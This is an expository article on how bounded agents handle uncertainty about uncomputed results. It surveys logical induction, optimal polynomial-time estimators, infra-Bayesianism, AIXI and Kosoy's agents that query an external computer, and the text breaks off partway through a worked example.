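# Agents that resolve computational uncertainty by querying an external computer

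## Why would an agent be uncertain about the result of a computation?

Computational uncertainty is uncertainty about the result of a computation that is fully specified but that nobody has run. Any person or machine with limited computing power faces it, because a program's text determines its output, but working out that output can take hours or centuries. Philosophers have discussed it since the 1960s as part of the problem of logical uncertainty. AI theorists took it up because an artificial agent must often decide which computations to perform before it knows their results. One line of work, due mainly to the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, treats running a program as an experiment. The agent sends a program to an external computer, observes the output, and learns from it as it learns from the outside world.

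The usual example is a digit of pi. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks for the digit in position 10^100 and suggests that a reader's natural response is to give each possible digit a probability of about 1/10. Suppose somebody sells a ticket that costs one dollar and pays fifteen if that digit is a 7. At a probability of 1/10, the ticket is worth $1.50, so buying it looks sensible. But the digit isn't random, and anyone who could run a program for pi long enough would know whether the ticket is worth fifteen dollars or nothing. The situation becomes quite ordinary if the ticket depends instead on the result of a short program that takes an hour to run on a laptop. The buyer can decide now or wait an hour for the result before deciding.

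### Logical omniscience

Standard probability theory does not allow that 1/10. Most Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, accept two norms that Lopez-Wild sets out in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*. An agent's beliefs should form a probability function, and when the agent learns something, it should move to the probabilities conditional on what it learned. If one statement entails another, a probability function must give the second at least as much probability as the first. The axioms of arithmetic and the definition of pi together entail the digit, so an agent that is certain of both must also be certain of the digit. This requirement, that an agent give probability one to every logical consequence of what it knows, is called logical omniscience.

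An ideal Bayesian agent can learn nothing from a computer. If a particular digit of pi is 7, the agent gave probability one to "the digit is 7" before anything ran, and conditioning on a certainty leaves every other probability unchanged. The statistician Leonard Savage noticed that a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even when the computation costs more than the prize. Hacking took up Savage's problem in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) and pointed out that it is entirely general, not specific to pi.

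Omniscience is further out of reach than it might seem, even if it is an ideal that real agents should approach as closely as they can. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that no Turing machine can compute a probability function that gives probability one to every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the natural numbers. If a machine could compute such a function, it could go through the sentences of arithmetic one at a time and keep either each sentence or its negation, so that everything kept so far has positive joint probability. At least one of the two always works, and the machine can find it in finite time. The resulting collection would be consistent and settle every sentence of arithmetic, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out a program that generates such a collection.

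A machine can compute some functions of this kind in the limit, by printing a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right value. But no guess is guaranteed to be close, and Mercier and colleagues conclude that for finite beings such a function is as useless as one that nobody can define.

Philosophers disagree about whether a norm that no one can meet still binds anyone. In Lopez-Wild's account of the dispute, Jennifer Carr defends such a norm by arguing that a theory for limited agents has to decide which limitations count as excuses, and that only convention settles this. David Thorstad answers that the fixed features of an agent's cognitive architecture settle it. The norm also provides no interesting way to distinguish a careful planner from someone who plans by horoscope, since both fall short of it. Lopez-Wild's compromise is to require only what some Turing machine could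 do with unlimited time and memory. That still assumes too much of someone buying the ticket on pi. The digit is computable, so an agent with unlimited time has no uncertainty about it, and the buyer is uncertain only because their time is limited.

Theories of logical uncertainty, such as logical induction, change the rules of probability so that an agent can coherently assign probability 1/10 to a particular value of the digit. Learning theory instead studies how well an agent performs in the long run, regardless of its internal reasoning.

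### Learning and regret

In each cycle of reinforcement learning, an agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. The history is all the actions and observations so far, and a policy is a rule that picks the next action for every possible history. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the agent and environment as two machines that read each other's output and each keep a private working memory. This model has no separate computer to which the agent could send a calculation, and it doesn't account for the time the agent spends thinking.

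The agent does not know which environment it is in. Its hypothesis class is the set of descriptions of the environment that it entertains, whether or not it can learn which of them is true, and its prior is a probability distribution over that class. Regret measures the price of not knowing: the reward that the agent loses compared with the best policy for the true hypothesis. Write $\mu$ for the environment, $\pi$ for the agent's policy and $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, between 0 and 1. Then

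$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\mu,\gamma)=\max_{\pi'}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi'}[U_\gamma]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U_\gamma],\qquad U_\gamma=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t .$$

$U_\gamma$ is a weighted average of all rewards, with a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the agent looks further ahead, and any fixed period of early mistakes matters less. Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* defines a hypothesis class as learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each $\gamma$, whose regret goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1 in every environment of the class. An agent following these policies doesn't know at the start which environment it is in, but when $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, it does about as well as if it had known.

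The standard example of a learnable class is a finite set of "bandit" environments, modelled on slot machines, where the result of each pull depends only on which lever the agent pulls. An agent can learn such a class by mostly pulling the lever with the best average so far and occasionally trying the others, at a rate that falls towards zero. Matolcsi extends this result to environments with finitely many hidden states, as long as the agent can get from any state to any other. By another theorem, if a countable class is learnable and a Bayesian agent's prior gives every member some weight, then the policies that maximise expected reward under that prior also learn the class. Finding such a policy is usually too much work for any computer, so practical algorithms are designed to achieve a low regret bound instead.

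In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) argues for requiring low regret in every environment, even though a good average over the prior is easier to define. Kosoy's reason is that the average runs over a large ensemble of possible universes, whereas we observe a single universe, which is not even a member of that ensemble. In Kosoy's view, an agent has learned a fact when it behaves optimally given that fact, and a regret bound makes this precise, including how fast the agent learns.

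Computational uncertainty makes it important to distinguish sample complexity, the amount of data an agent needs, from running time, the amount of computing it does with that data. Either can be large while the other is small. Kosoy describes a game in which the agent types bits into a terminal until it finds a password. Each hypothesis is trivial to describe and simulate, but there are about a million twenty-bit passwords, and the agent can find the right one only by trial and error. The discussion below *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) includes an example of the opposite case. An unknown function assigns a number to every network of points and links. The number is either the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to each other, or the size of the largest group with no links between them. Both are very hard to compute for large networks.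 Yet the agent can tell the two hypotheses apart by asking for a single value, that of a network in which all $n$ points are linked to each other. The answer is $n$ under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second. A reply in the same discussion accepts the example but calls such cases contrived, because a class that an agent can feasibly learn rarely contains hypotheses that it cannot feasibly evaluate.

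### Traps and missing hypotheses

Some classes of environments are not learnable at any speed. For example, a class might contain two environments. In the first, going left on the first move leads to heaven, with reward 1 forever, and going right leads to hell, with reward 0 forever. In the second, the outcomes are swapped. An agent that goes left with probability $p$ has regret $1-p$ in the first environment and $p$ in the second. These add up to 1, so its regret is at least one half in one of the environments, however far ahead it looks. An action like this, whose bad consequences can never be undone, is called a trap. Matolcsi remarks that the real world is full of traps, death being the obvious one, and that learning theory has no good account of what an agent should do about them. Most guarantees assume that there are no traps.

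The guarantees also assume that the truth is somewhere in the hypothesis class. When it is not, learning theorists call the problem non-realizable. This can be harmless. Gelb considers an agent that believes it is watching a coin with an unknown bias and predicts by Laplace's rule, under which the probability of heads after $h$ heads in $n$ flips is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. If the flips alternate between heads and tails, the prediction settles at one half, which is wrong about the mechanism but close to the best prediction a biased-coin model can make. If the flips instead come in runs that double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails), the agent gives tails a probability of 11/17 after those fifteen flips, and sixteen heads follow. At the end of every run, the agent puts close to two thirds on the outcome that is about to stop, and each time it takes longer to recover.

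A low regret bound on a hypothesis class doesn't guarantee good performance outside it, as Matolcsi shows with an admittedly artificial example. Suppose an agent has two actions, one of which is always better, and its hypothesis class contains only slot machines. It plays the worse action as long as its observations alternate perfectly, and switches permanently to the better action the first time they don't. This policy has very low regret on the whole class, because slot machines almost never alternate for long. But in a world where the observations always alternate, the agent plays the worse action forever.

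A bounded agent cannot work with a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent itself has, a limit Gelb calls irreflexivity. An exact hypothesis about the physical world takes more, as does one about any environment that contains the agent or others like it, so the world lies outside the hypotheses the agent can use.

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, is an attempt to get guarantees in this situation. Its basic tool is the credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions, which is used when the agent has no good reason to pick a single distribution. If an agent knows only that a coin's probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.7, the credal set contains every distribution in that range. The agent values each option by its worst-case expected reward. An even-odds bet of one dollar on heads has a worst-case expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 =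 −0.2 dollars, so the agent declines it.

Gelb gives an example in which caution that might seem excessive is useful. There are two independent yes-or-no questions, each with a probability of one half for yes, and a very good predictor, Omega, chooses which one to ask. The player can bet on an answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong, or pass. A Bayesian player has a single distribution over the answers and Omega's choice. Under that distribution, whichever question Omega asks, either yes or no has a probability of at least one half, so a bet seems to be worth at least 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05 dollars. But Omega predicts the player's answers and, whenever the player would get a question wrong, asks such a question. The player is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so the true value of betting is 0.275 − 0.75 = −0.475 dollars a round. An infra-Bayesian player includes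 every way Omega might choose in its credal set, finds that any bet has a negative worst-case value, and passes.

The player in this story never needs to simulate Omega, because a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. This makes the approach attractive for agents with small computers. How much it helps in general is less clear. Matolcsi worked through the theory and called the general performance guarantees it could prove so far pretty weak, though worth pursuing.

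### AIXI and the limits of computing

Hutter's ideal agent AIXI takes the most ambitious approach to keeping the truth inside the hypothesis class, which is to include every environment that a computer program can generate. Its prior gives more weight to shorter programs, and it chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under that mixture. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) notes that with a class this large, assuming that it contains the truth is a rather weak assumption. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats AIXI as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence, optimal over all computable environments. "Optimal" here means best on average under the prior. Kosoy observes that AIXI has no regret bound over its own class, because the class includes pairs of environments like the two heavens and hells above.

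AIXI cannot be built because it is incomputable, which Hutter calls the model's major drawback. Leike and Hutter showed that it is not even computable in the limit. This is partly because two actions can have exactly the same value. Either action will then do, but checking whether the values are exactly equal can take infinite computation. A version that accepts any action within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best is computable in the limit. One could in principle run this version, stop it at any time and take its current answer, but one would not know whether it had run for long enough.

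Limiting time and program length makes the agent computable but not practical. Hutter's bounded version, AIXItl, does at least as well, in a sense that Hutter defines, as any other agent whose program has at most $l$ bits and takes at most $t$ steps per cycle, but its computation time is of the order $t\cdot 2^{l}$. Even for a program of 100 bits, about the length of a twelve-letter word, the factor $2^{l}$ is roughly $10^{30}$. Kosoy reports that priors which penalise slow programs, such as Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, also typically lead to agents that are computable but intractable, meaning that the time they need grows too fast for them to be run in practice.

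The standard tractable priors cover Markov decision processes, in which the agent sees the current state and the next state depends only on that state and the agent's action. When there are few states, an agent can approach the best possible performance in reasonable time. Kosoy notes that these priors exclude traps, usually don't favor simple explanations, and can't express a sophisticated model of the real world. If traps are allowed, even approximately optimal planning becomes NP-hard. Hidden states alone also make planning harder. Leike and Hutter cite the result that, when the agent cannot see the whole state, deciding whether some policy earns more than a given amount is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer with a modest memory can solve.

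A bounded agent therefore loses the usual guarantee either way, because it cannot compute the theorem's policy if the class of environments is rich, and the theorem does not cover its actual environment if the class is poor. Even AIXI sometimes has the second problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI is not computable, so an environment that contains another AIXI falls outside the class.

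*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) also points out that AIXI's policy maximises reward without taking the agent's own computation into account, although an environment with a short description can require a great deal of computation to predict. For example, a few lines of text can completely describe an environment that rewards the agent for naming remote digits of pi. Once AIXI has settled on that description, it answers correctly every time. A bounded agent may arrive at the same correct description and still not know what to answer, because it has not worked out what the description implies.

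Wyeth (2025) argues in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that studying AIXI directly can reveal little about agents that use calculators or scratchpads, because AIXI would have no use for either. Wyeth, who describes himself as an AIXI enthusiast, had tried to imagine a version of AIXI that sends a few bits of advice to a weaker reasoning engine, but gave up because AIXI's computing power left nothing of interest to study. He divides existing research on computational uncertainty into work that tries to assign probabilities to statements about computations and work that declines to. The first group includes updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a whole policy in advance instead of revising its plans as evidence arrives. He says the best current proposals for updateless decision theory beat every polynomial-time heuristic but take exponential time. The second group includes infra-Bayesianism,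 which he describes as an effort to invent algorithms with provably good properties. He considers infra-Bayesianism more promising, but cautions that a superintelligent system might have found better algorithms than the ones its designers analysed.

Kosoy's proposal for computational uncertainty treats the choice of which program to run as an action and the program's output as an observation. Someone waiting for a program to finish is in much the same position as someone who has pulled a lever and is waiting to see what it does. The agent needs a class of hypotheses about what programs output, some of which the runs will refute, but it does not need coherent probabilities over all of arithmetic beforehand. Regret can measure how well the agent does with these hypotheses. Kosoy called this Turing reinforcement learning in 2019 and has spoken of metacognitive agents since 2023. Whether the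 agent has a learning guarantee depends on what it can learn from the programs it has time to run, and on whether its hypotheses about the other programs are simple enough for it to use.

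## How have theories of logical uncertainty dealt with programs not yet run?

Most theories of logical uncertainty address what a reasoner should believe before a program's result arrives. In these theories, the reasoner does not choose which program to run, and results come from outside in an order it doesn't control.

In 1967, Hacking proposed loosening the rule about entailment that leads to logical omniscience, so that it applies only once somebody has proved the entailment. Under this version, the buyer of the ticket on pi may give a 7 a probability of 1/10 until someone works out the digit. But the looser rule barely constrains the probability before then, so it would also allow the buyer to put 90% on a 7 for no reason.

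The statistician I. J. Good used the term "dynamic probability" for an estimate that a reasoner makes in limited time and can change by thinking, without any new observation. A chess program may give White a 60% chance of winning after one second and 80% after a minute, although no piece has moved. Such estimates can't obey the usual axioms of probability because, as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) explains, making a set of estimates obey them takes computation. For example, two equivalent sentences should have the same probability, but a reasoner who hasn't yet found the proof of their equivalence has no way of knowing that they are equivalent. Hacking and Good left open how to tell good estimates from bad ones before they satisfy the axioms.

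### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) bases its answer on betting. A classical argument for the axioms of probability is that anyone who violates them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who knows a logical fact that the other person doesn't can also construct a Dutch book, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe from every bookmaker. *Logical Induction* requires safety only from bookmakers with limited computing power.

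The reasoner gives every sentence of a formal language a price between zero and one dollar, and revises these prices every day, without end. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 1/10. Some sentences are claims about programs, such as "this program outputs 0 on input 7". A "deductive process" releases theorems over time. In the standard example, the theorems available by day $n$ are those with a proof in Peano arithmetic of at most $n$ characters.

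A trader is a program that produces a list of orders to buy and sell shares each day. It is efficiently computable if the time it takes on day $n$ is at most polynomial in $n$. This choice of limit is not crucial, according to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory. One very simple trader compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, without using the sentence's meaning.

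The size of a trader's order may depend on the day's prices, but it must change continuously as they change. Otherwise there might be no workable price for the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents". Traders would buy it at any price below 50 cents, because it would be true, and sell it at 50 cents or more, because it would be false. If a trader's orders have to change continuously from buying to selling, there is a price in between at which the trader does neither.

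Suppose that the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is stuck at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the theorem appears, every share is certain to be worth a dollar. From then on the trader gains 50 cents a day forever, and all it ever risked was the money it spent before the theorem appeared. In general, write $T_i$ for the trades made on day $i$, $D_n$ for the theorems released by day $n$, and $\mathbb{W}$ for an assignment of true or false to every sentence that fits those theorems as far as the simple rules for "and", "or" and "not" can tell. A trader exploits the market if the set of values

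$$\Big\{\,\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Big)\;:\;n\ge 1,\ \mathbb{W}\text{ consistent with }D_n\Big\}$$

is bounded below but not above, which means that its possible losses are limited and its possible gains are not. A logical inductor is a computable series of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

This definition also rewards traders for spotting inconsistent prices on sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose that "$A$ or $B$" is provable but neither $A$ nor $B$ is, and that a share in $A$ costs 20 cents and a share in $B$ costs 30 cents. Ten of each cost five dollars. Once "$A$ or $B$" appears among the theorems, the twenty shares are together worth at least ten dollars.

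Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. The construction lists every efficiently computable trader by pairing each program with each polynomial and stopping the program after the number of steps the polynomial allows. It gives each trader a budget and scales down any order that could lose more than that. It then combines the traders into one firm, which adds a trader every day and gives trader $k$ with a budget of $b$ dollars a weight of $2^{-k-b}$. If any single trader could exploit the market, the firm could too.

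The last part of the algorithm is a market maker, which examines the firm's orders before setting the day's prices. It chooses prices at which the firm gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist because the orders are continuous, and the market maker finds them by trying one set of fractions after another. However many days pass, the firm gains less than $\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots=1$ dollar in total, so neither the firm nor any of its traders exploits the market.

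A logical inductor can learn about programs long before anyone has run them. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although there is no general proof that it does. For each input $n$, the sentence "the output on $n$ is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, and running the program proves it. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the probability the inductor assigns to the $n$th sentence on day $n$ approaches 1 as $n$ grows, no matter how much later the proof arrives. The sum of the probabilities it assigns to the three outputs also approaches 1, even if nobody can predict which output will occur.

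"Logical Induction" considers a list of digits of pi whose positions grow so fast that computing the digits soon becomes infeasible. The $n$th sentence says that the $n$th digit on the list is a 7, and a share in it pays a dollar if it is true. Suppose the list is pseudorandom, meaning that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's own prices, can select an endless series of these sentences that are true more or less often than one time in ten. Then the price of the $n$th sentence on day $n$ approaches 10 cents. If the price kept dropping below 5 cents, a trader could buy a share each time. About a tenth of these shares would eventually pay out, so the trader would make at least 5 cents a share on average. It would exploit the market as long as it limited the number of unsettled shares it held at once.

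This justifies the 1/10 in a way that Hacking's rule could not, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide about one ticket today. The theorem is about the limit of a series of prices, which doesn't depend on any single price, so the price of a particular digit on a particular day could be anything.

The theory also doesn't specify the running time for computing a day's prices. That time depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and candidate prices, which the definition leaves open, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "abysmal". To check a single set of prices, the market maker has to go through every possible combination of truth values for the sentences being traded, and there can be up to $2^k$ combinations for $k$ sentences. A "day" is a step of the algorithm, not a fixed length of time, so learning something by day $n$ may take far longer than running the program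 itself.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no logical inductor has a computable rate of convergence that covers all theorems. Suppose a program could name, for every theorem and every margin $\varepsilon$, a day after which the price stays above $1-\varepsilon$. One could then test whether a sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking whether, for some $\varepsilon$, the price falls short after the named day. One of these searches must succeed, because the price of a sentence that isn't a theorem settles below one dollar. This would be a general method for deciding what is provable, and no such method exists.

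### The best estimate a fast program can make

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) limits the reasoner's own computing time. In its opening example, two friends see a car with the number 7614829, and one offers odds of ten to one that it isn't prime. The other can't test this in their head, but can see that the number isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. About 6% of numbers of this size are prime, and ruling out these three factors raises the figure to about 22%, so the bet is worth taking. (The friend who takes it loses, since the number is 271 × 28099.) Kosoy prefers questions like this one, which a known amount of computation can settle, to questions such as whether there is an odd perfect number, where a bet might never be settled.

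To say what makes 22% a good answer, one has to consider more than one number. As MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, explains, the best answer to a single question is simply the truth, and a program that happens to contain the truth can print it immediately. Judging a program by its worst answer doesn't work either, because if it can't solve the problem exactly, then the best it can do is to say 1/2 every time. Kosoy therefore assumes a probability distribution $D^k$ over questions, where $k$ is a measure of their difficulty, and judges programs by their average squared error. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the answer to question $x$ is yes and 0 if it is no. A program $P$ that runs in time polynomial in $k$ is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if, for every other such program $Q$,

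$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D^k}\big[(P(k,x)-f(x))^2\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D^k}\big[(Q(k,x)-f(x))^2\big]+\varepsilon(k),$$

where $\varepsilon(k)$ shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in $k$. Kosoy also studies versions with other standards for how small $\varepsilon$ has to be.

Squared error is a "proper" score, meaning that stating the real chance gives the best result on average. Suppose the answer to a tenth of the questions is yes, and no fast program can distinguish these from the rest. A program that always outputs $p$ has an average error of $0.1(1-p)^2+0.9p^2$, which is smallest at $p=0.1$. Kosoy shows that, under suitable conditions, optimal estimators behave much like ordinary probabilities. They are well calibrated, they add up correctly for mutually exclusive events, and any two for the same problem differ very little on average.

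Whether such an estimator exists depends on the help it gets. One of Kosoy's theorems covers every problem of this kind, but it allows the program an "advice string", a short hint that depends on the difficulty and the time available. The hint in the proof is the best short program for the job. The estimator is fast only once someone has found that program, which may take a great deal of computation or even be impossible.

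A second theorem covers problems for which one can efficiently generate random questions together with their answers, or at least with unbiased estimates of the answers. For example, factoring a large number is hard, but multiplying two primes is easy and produces a number whose factors are known. The estimator generates many such examples, tries every program up to a certain length on them, and uses the one with the smallest error to answer a new question. It therefore learns from the results of computations, but the examples are random, and it cannot choose more informative ones.

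Some problems have no optimal estimator without help, and the digits of pi can easily be among them. Suppose there is only one question at each difficulty $k$, whether the digit in position $10^k$ is a 7. One program always answers yes and another always answers no, so for every $k$ one of them is exactly right. An optimal estimator has to do about as well as each program at every $k$, so it has to get the digit right. If no fast program can compute these digits, then no estimator is optimal, including one that always answers 1/10. Making 1/10 optimal requires changing the question, for instance by drawing the position at random from an enormous range. A logical inductor doesn't need this change, because its prices only have to be right in the long run and not at every $k$.

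Kosoy's definition treats all programs within the polynomial limit alike, however much computation they use. MacFie argues that a full theory would also have to specify how to trade accuracy against computation, but uses a fixed limit for simplicity. A fixed limit leaves out the ticket buyer's choice of whether to run a program when an hour on a laptop would settle the question.

### Judging hypotheses by the reward they deliver

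Logical inductors and optimal estimators both produce probabilities, which must still be turned into decisions. Bounded inductive rationality, a theory Abram Demski helped develop, deals with decisions directly. Its agent faces a long series of decision problems, which may include bets on digits of pi or games against other agents. Each hypothesis pairs a recommended action with a predicted reward. The agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose recommendations yield the high rewards predicted.

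Suppose the agent can repeatedly choose between $1.20 in cash and a ticket that pays $15 if some new remote digit of pi is a 7. One hypothesis recommends the ticket and predicts a reward of $10 each time. The agent tests it, earns about $1.50 per ticket on average, and stops relying on it. Another hypothesis also recommends the ticket but predicts only $1.50, which matches the average. In the theory of bounded inductive rationality, such agents provably learn to value random and pseudorandom lotteries at their expected reward. The agent therefore learns to take the ticket, and it can do so without assigning a probability to any sentence of arithmetic.

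The theory also covers games in which the other players predict the agent, where assuming logical omniscience can lead to contradictions. But to test a hypothesis, the agent has to follow its recommendation in a real decision, which is fine for small bets but could be disastrous if one of the options is a trap.

### Kosoy's complaints about logical induction

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy says that logical induction might be useful in an agent that chooses which programs to run. But Kosoy objects that logical induction concerns beliefs and not rewards, has only asymptotic guarantees, ignores the resources that computation uses, and doesn't use what it learns to learn better.

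Logical induction guarantees nothing about how well an agent achieves its goals. MacFie does connect accurate beliefs to reward, pointing out that for any proper score one can devise a decision problem in which the reward is exactly that score. But most decisions depend on a few particular facts, and a reasoner can assign excellent probabilities to a million sentences and a poor one to the sentence that matters. Optimal estimators have the same weakness unless the distribution of questions matches the agent's needs. Bounded inductive rationality partly addresses this problem because its agent judges hypotheses by the reward they deliver, but it doesn't limit how much reward the agent loses before it has tested enough of them.

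Kosoy objects to asymptotic guarantees partly because a logical inductor learns from a fixed sequence of theorems, which Kosoy calls "bound to be astronomically inefficient". In Kosoy's view, an agent should instead choose which programs to run so that it learns from few examples. Garrabrant and colleagues concede much of this. Their algorithm has no way of "thinking about what to think about", and users can't direct it to concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture, for example. They speculate that another program could direct it by querying a partly trained inductor for facts related to the conjecture and deciding when to train it further.

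The proof that rates of convergence are uncomputable doesn't rule out a computable rate for an agent that cares only about programs with a known time limit. The proof relies on sentences for which no search is sure to find either a proof or a refutation, whereas this agent can always settle a question by running the program. Kosoy's estimators show that a theory restricted to such questions can limit how far an estimate falls short of the best one at each level of difficulty. But the definition is asymptotic, and it leaves open how large $\varepsilon(k)$ is for any particular $k$.

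The objection that these methods need too much computation requires some qualification. Logical induction limits the computational complexity of the traders, but not of the inductor, which has to avoid being exploited by any of them. Admitting only traders that run in linear time would reduce the computation the inductor needs, but would also make it less capable. An optimal estimator runs within the time limit, although finding its advice string may take longer. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* says that estimating how much computation a logical inductor needs for various tasks would be progress towards a theory of bounded rationality.

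None of these theories adequately addresses the complaint about learning to learn. A logical inductor has sensible beliefs about itself. For instance, the probability it assigns to a sentence today comes to match the probability it expects to assign later. But it never acts on such beliefs. Even if it assigned 99% probability to the claim that another method computes the same probabilities a thousand times faster, it would keep using the slow method. Similarly, Kosoy's estimator for problems with sample answers searches through all the short programs again for each new question.

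Demski had already replied to the charge of infeasibility in 2019, in an exchange with Kosoy about whether learning agents need logic at all. Demski wanted to model how people make reasonable guesses about unproved mathematics. He agreed that logical induction is infeasible and can't be how people do it, but said it at least gives some idea of what doing the task well means. Garrabrant and colleagues similarly defend their theory by comparing it to Ray Solomonoff's method for predicting any computable sequence. Nobody can run that method either, but its basic idea of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is now common in machine learning.

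This is a good reply to the complaint about computation, because a standard can be useful long before anyone can meet it with a practical amount of computing. It is a less convincing reply to Kosoy's objection about reward, which is that the standard measures the wrong thing. Kosoy did credit logical induction as one reason for moving from complete Bayesian models to hypotheses that describe only part of the world, but didn't think that logic was the important part. The betting construction may matter more, since a 2025 algorithm with proven regret bounds resembles a logical inductor.

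## How is a learning agent connected to a computer it can query?

In the same 2019 exchange in which Demski defended logical induction, Kosoy answered Demski's essay in favour of logic with a proposal that Kosoy called "rather half-baked" and credited to their discussion. The proposal was to connect a reinforcement learner to a computer and let the learner choose any program for the computer to run. Its name, Turing reinforcement learning, comes from the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

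The computer runs each requested program for a limited time. If the program hasn't finished by then, the agent learns only that it hasn't finished. The agent starts out certain that the answers are consistent, so if a program once returns 7, the agent expects it to return 7 again. The designer can also build in some knowledge of how programs work, for instance that adding zero to a program's output changes nothing. But Kosoy doubted that a designer could build in anything as strong as the ability to prove theorems about programs in Peano arithmetic and still have an algorithm that anyone could run.

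### Two interfaces

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy describes the agent as having an external interface and an internal one. The external interface carries the usual actions and observations, and the internal one carries programs and their outputs. If $A_0$ and $O_0$ are the sets of external actions and observations, and $A_1$ and $O_1$ are the sets of queries and outputs, then the agent's full sets of actions and observations are

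$$A=A_0\times A_1,\qquad O=O_0\times O_1 .$$

At each step the agent therefore chooses a pair: an action and a computation. The person considering the ticket on pi might choose "don't buy yet" and "run the program for this digit". An hour later, the external observation is that the seller is still there, and the internal one is that the digit is 3. The person then chooses "walk away" and "run nothing". The agent's success depends on what happens outside, so the query was useful only because its result could change the decision about the ticket.

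Kosoy calls the learning algorithm the core and the computer it queries the envelope. The core forms beliefs and decides which programs to run, while the envelope runs them and does no learning. The core interacts with the envelope as part of its environment, but an outside observer would consider the two together to be the agent. This makes regret harder to define, because the best policy used for comparison might already know every program's output or might also have to query the envelope.

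By 2023 Kosoy had dropped the name Turing reinforcement learning, because "reinforcement learning" suggests an environment that the agent can learn, and so one without traps. Kosoy now hoped that an agent able to compute before it acts could also cope with some environments that contain traps, and called it a metacognitive agent. The funding proposal *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* lists metacognitive agents as one of the three main research areas of the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, which then consisted of Kosoy and Appel. It presents them as a way to explain logical uncertainty and symbolic reasoning, and eventually to formalise how an agent might improve its own learning.

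### Deciding what to run and when

Kosoy claimed in 2019 that the advantage of querying an external computer was better management of computing resources. The designer of an ordinary learner allocates these resources in advance by choosing which hypotheses to include in the prior. If the designer includes hypotheses that take an hour to evaluate, the agent may have to spend that hour every time it consults one. If the designer leaves them out, the agent can never learn them, even if one is true and well worth an hour of computing.

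An agent with an envelope can hold the hypothesis "this phenomenon behaves like program P" without running P. For example, an agent that looks after a boat might suspect that the water level in the harbour follows a certain tide program. The hypothesis takes little space to store, even if the program is slow, and the agent runs the program for tomorrow morning only if it is thinking of sailing then. The hypothesis is also partial, because it describes the water level but not the weather or the other boats.

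The same form of hypothesis can describe the entire world, if some program generates the world. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argues that an agent could then have an exact description of its environment and be uncertain only about what the description implies. This removes one reason why the truth lies outside a bounded agent's hypothesis class, but the agent still couldn't run a program for the whole world. It would have to act on what it could learn about that program by running programs that require less computation.

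Kosoy expected that one could start from known regret bounds for partial hypotheses and show that this agent does better than an ordinary learner with the same resources, but had not worked out the details in 2019.

### A short slow program and a long fast one

Kosoy's main example involves two programs, P1 and P2, that always give the same output. P1 is short and slow, and P2 is long and fast. Kosoy gives no numbers, so suppose P1 is 50 bits long and takes an hour, while P2 is 5,000 bits long and takes a second. Once a day, a box displays a new number and gives the agent ten seconds to answer 0 or 1. The correct answer is P1's output on that number. The box pays a dollar for a correct answer and then displays what the answer was.

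The box follows both P1 (hypothesis H1) and P2 (hypothesis H2). There are about $2^{50}$ programs of 50 bits. If a wrong program agrees with the box at random half the time, each day's answer eliminates about half of the remaining wrong programs. After 60 days, the expected number of wrong programs left is $2^{50}/2^{60}$, or about 0.001, so the agent can learn H1 in two months. By the same reasoning, learning H2 from the box alone would take 5,010 days, or nearly fourteen years.

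H1 doesn't help the agent earn anything, because P1 takes an hour and the box waits only ten seconds. The agent knows exactly how the box works, but it still has to guess and makes 50 cents a day on average.

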